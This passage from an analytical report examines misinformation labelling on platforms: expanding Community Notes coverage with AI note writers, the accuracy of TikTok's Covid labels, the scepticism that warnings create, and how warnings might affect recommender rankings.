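As an alternative, Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the ratings behind it are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind several notes that X has already published. In a simulation with 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 additional notes, which raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. But it missed about a quarter of the notes that X did publish. Coverage would still be low under this rule, at roughly 11 per cent of proposed notes, and the median time saved was less than an hour.

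### Automated labelling

X has increased the number of notes much more by letting AI systems write them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025, when X admitted the first AI writer, and September 2026. X's own AI writer wrote 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026. Human ratings still decide which notes appear.

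Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are assessing their own product. The 86 per cent figure also comes from comparing two dates, not posts with and without access to AI writers, so other changes could explain some of the rise. But AI notes seem to reach posts that people hadn't covered, as 42 per cent of posts with a published note had no note proposed by a human. Some of these might have received one if the AI hadn't written first.

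Nobody knows how many misleading posts there are on X, so we can't work out from an 86 per cent rise in notes what share of those posts have one. The AI writers also choose only from lists of posts that users have questioned, for instance by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. Posts on the longest list account for about 8 per cent of all post views on X. A recommender may show an anti-vaccine video mainly to people who agree with it, and they are unlikely to ask for a correction.

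Wider coverage could also change how much coverage users expect. If actual and perceived coverage both double, their ratio stays the same, so under the model labels remain on the same side of the break-even point. Automation improves the balance if coverage grows faster than people's estimate of it. Announcing that AI now checks the platform could worsen the balance by raising that estimate faster than coverage grows.

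Raters seem to find AI-written notes at least as good as human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 1.1 per cent of the AI notes ended up with the status "not helpful", compared with 4.1 per cent of the human notes. X published 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human notes, but the AI notes tended to be submitted later and so received fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

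Helpfulness ratings don't measure accuracy, since a fluent, neutral note can be wrong. The AI's advantage was larger for text than for posts with images or videos. It did particularly well on health and medicine, which is encouraging for vaccine content, but its lead nearly disappeared among right-leaning raters.

A platform could skip the human raters and let software label videos directly, but it would have to decide what counts as misinformation. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, a 2026 paper, compared seven models on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. It reports that measured performance depended heavily on where the researchers drew the line between misinformation and other claims. Models that could search recent news did much better on claims from 2024, so a system without such access would probably struggle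 with new rumours.

### Labels on the wrong videos

TikTok's Covid-19 labels are an example of wide labelling by a crude rule. Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou (2022), in *Learn the Facts About COVID-19*, collected more than 41,000 videos with Covid-related hashtags in May 2021. TikTok had labelled 46 per cent of them, usually with "Learn more about COVID-19 vaccines" or "Learn the facts about COVID-19". The labels seemed to follow the hashtags, appearing on 99 per cent of videos tagged #coronavirus but only 10 per cent of those tagged #mask.

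The researchers then watched a random sample and judged whether each of the 222 videos about Covid-19 contained misinformation or other harmful content. The counts below follow from their results.

| Videos about Covid-19 | With a label | Without a label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Harmless | 83 | 102 | 185 |
| Total | 103 | 119 | 222 |

In Ling and colleagues' study, 83 of the 103 labelled videos, or about 81 per cent, were harmless. They write in their discussion that 37 per cent of the labelled videos were harmless, but that is the share of all 222 videos. The labels were therefore much less selective than the 37 per cent figure suggests.

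Labels appeared on 54 per cent of harmful videos, a high share compared with other platforms. They also appeared on 45 per cent of harmless videos, and in a sample of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. About 19 per cent of labelled videos were harmful, compared with 14 per cent of unlabelled ones, so whether a video had a label gave viewers almost no reason to change how much they trusted it.

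The labels didn't say any video was false, and TikTok may have meant them only as a link to reliable information. If viewers read them that way, a label on a World Health Organization video does no obvious harm, though Ling and colleagues count it as a mistake. Deciding which videos were harmful was also partly subjective. When two researchers coded the same 50 videos, they agreed less about whether a video needed a label than about anything else they coded.

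Videos without labels had a median of 24,800 likes, compared with 4,900 for those with labels, but this doesn't show that labels reduced engagement. Among labelled videos, the median was 194,000 for those with the general Covid-19 label and 559 for those with the vaccine label. Both labels are mild, so a gap this large probably reflects differences between the videos.

A stronger label would make the same mistakes do more harm. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, who relied on warning labels when deciding which news to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo think people have learned from experience that labels are mostly correct, and so trust them even in settings where mistakes are more common. They conclude that choosing carefully what to label matters more than trying to label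 everything false.

If TikTok had replaced its labels with "This video contains misinformation", it would have put that warning on about four harmless videos for every harmful one. Vaccines were the most common topic among the harmless labelled videos, and those that took a side supported vaccination. Viewers who trusted the warnings could have become less confident in vaccines, even if every correct warning had worked perfectly.

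Warnings on harmless videos are hard to avoid when harmful videos are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of recommended videos are harmful and a classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of both harmful and harmless videos. Among 1,000 videos, it would put warnings on about 48 of the 50 harmful ones and about 48 of the 950 harmless ones, so half of the warnings would be wrong.

A platform can avoid most of these errors by warning only when it is nearly certain, but then it will miss more harmful videos. Human review also helps. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 per cent of the Community Notes examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. X achieves that accuracy partly by publishing few notes, so some of its low coverage comes from avoiding mistakes.

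### Doubt about true content

According to the implied-truth argument, people will trust unlabelled videos too much. But broad warnings about misinformation can make people doubt accurate information as well.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant in the treatment groups saw two posts at the top of a mock Facebook feed with fact-checks, tips for judging the news or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of several other true and false claims.

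In the United States, most of the posts lowered belief in false claims, but most also lowered belief in true ones. The results in Poland were similar, though fewer kinds of post reduced belief in false claims there. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant. Posts that told people misinformation is rarer than they might think also lowered belief in true claims.

In the United States, fact-check posts that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true claims by 0.11. News coverage of misinformation without any context lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and in true claims by 0.13. Only the fact-checks made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones.

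Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of trust in true information can matter, because people see far more true information than false. If losing a point of belief in a true claim does as much harm as losing a point in a false claim does good, then by their figures the American fact-checks did more good than harm only if false claims made up more than about 23 per cent of what people see. In the 2022 audit that started from a World Health Organization clip, anti-vaccine videos made up less than 6 per cent of YouTube's recommendations.

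That comparison is too pessimistic as a forecast for labels. A false belief about vaccines can do more damage than slightly lower confidence in an accurate news story. The effects in the United States had also disappeared a week later, though people who keep seeing warnings might stay sceptical. Hoes and colleagues didn't test labels attached to particular items, which give people less reason to doubt everything else. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, a general warning lowered belief in true headlines, but not when participants also saw "Rated false" tags on false ones.

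Other research suggests the concern is reasonable. Lubag (2024), in *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, describes another paper that found warnings and fact-checks may reduce the credibility of accurate news. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people already tend to be too sceptical of news, and more so when headlines come with pictures. A vague warning increases that scepticism.

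Scepticism and the implied-truth effect can both harm viewers, even if they offset each other in an experiment's average. For example, a viewer is worse off if they become more willing to believe an unlabelled anti-vaccine video and less willing to believe an accurate one.

Ofcom's notices didn't make people skip neutral videos more often, but those videos were about subjects such as pancakes and pull-ups. No trial has tested whether a misinformation notice before one vaccine video makes people doubt or skip an accurate vaccine video later. Nor has any trial tested how people respond when an accurate video is given such a notice by mistake.

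### How a warning could change later recommendations

A warning can also affect people who never see it. If many viewers skip the video, the recommender records fewer clicks and less watch time, and may then offer the video to fewer people. Suppose each day's recommendations are proportional to the previous day's viewing time, and a notice cuts viewing per recommendation by 10 per cent. After five days, the video would get 59 per cent of the recommendations it would otherwise have had. Small effects on individual viewers could therefore compound, although real recommenders use many other signals.

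The result could also go the other way, depending on how the system measures interest. In Ofcom's 2023 trial, the active-choice notice reduced average viewing time per video offered from about 24 seconds to 22. But among people who started the video, the average rose from about 24 seconds to 29. A recommender that counted every recommendation would treat the video as slightly less appealing. One that counted only the views that started would treat it as about a fifth more appealing, and might then recommend it more, even though the notice hadn't made anyone keener to watch.

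With auto-skip, engineers would have to decide how to treat a skip that happens when the timer runs out. If the system counts it as a rejection, the video will fall in the rankings even when viewers were only inattentive. If the system ignores it, auto-skip will protect the person watching without affecting anyone else.

Researchers haven't tested any of this with warnings before videos. The closest evidence comes from a field experiment on Reddit, where users vote posts up or down. For *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, Matias (2023) worked with the moderators of a news forum with 14 million subscribers. When someone posted an article from one of several tabloids that the forum's readers often reported as unreliable, software randomly assigned the discussion to get no message, a message asking readers to fact-check the article, or that message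 plus a suggestion to consider voting the article down. The experiment covered 1,104 discussions, and the software recorded each article's ranking every four minutes.

Matias worried that the messages would backfire because readers who checked an article would comment more, and Reddit's algorithm might treat the comments as a sign of popularity. Readers did post more links to evidence, but the articles didn't rise. In the analysis Matias had planned in advance, neither message had a clear effect on rankings. In a later analysis, which accounted for articles in the experiment competing with one another for places, the fact-checking message lowered articles by as many as 25 places out of 300. Since the first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, a fall of that size would hide an article from most readers.

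Articles also got lower vote scores when either message appeared, so the experiment is some evidence that a message can change both how readers vote and what an algorithm promotes. But both findings came from unplanned analyses, which makes them less certain. Oddly, the message suggesting a downvote lowered vote scores but had no detectable effect on rankings. Reddit users can also vote against an article after reading it, whereas a video recommender that relies on watch time might count a critical viewer who stays to the end as satisfied.

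If warnings do change rankings, the effect could be larger than anything they do to individual viewers. *It's the algorithm*, a study run with the search engine DuckDuckGo, covered more than 463,000 pages of results about Russia and Ukraine that included Russian state-affiliated media, which it classed as misinformation. Moving those sites well down the page cut their click rate from 5.8 to 2.9 per cent. Information panels, including one warning that Russia heavily censors its media's reporting on Ukraine, didn't significantly reduce those clicks.

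The panels applied to the whole page and people could easily ignore them, so the result is weak evidence about a notice that fills the screen. But the effect of ranking should be at least as strong with auto-play, which offers only one video at a time, so a harmful video that drops from first to second place won't play next.

When a warning leads a viewer to skip a video, another will play instead, and with partial labelling that one may be harmful but unlabelled. YouTube's retrieval model represents videos partly by what people tend to watch together, so the replacement for an anti-vaccine video could make the same claim without a warning. If that happened half the time, half of the exposure that the warning prevented would come back. The viewer might also think the unlabelled video is safe because the platform had just warned about a similar one.
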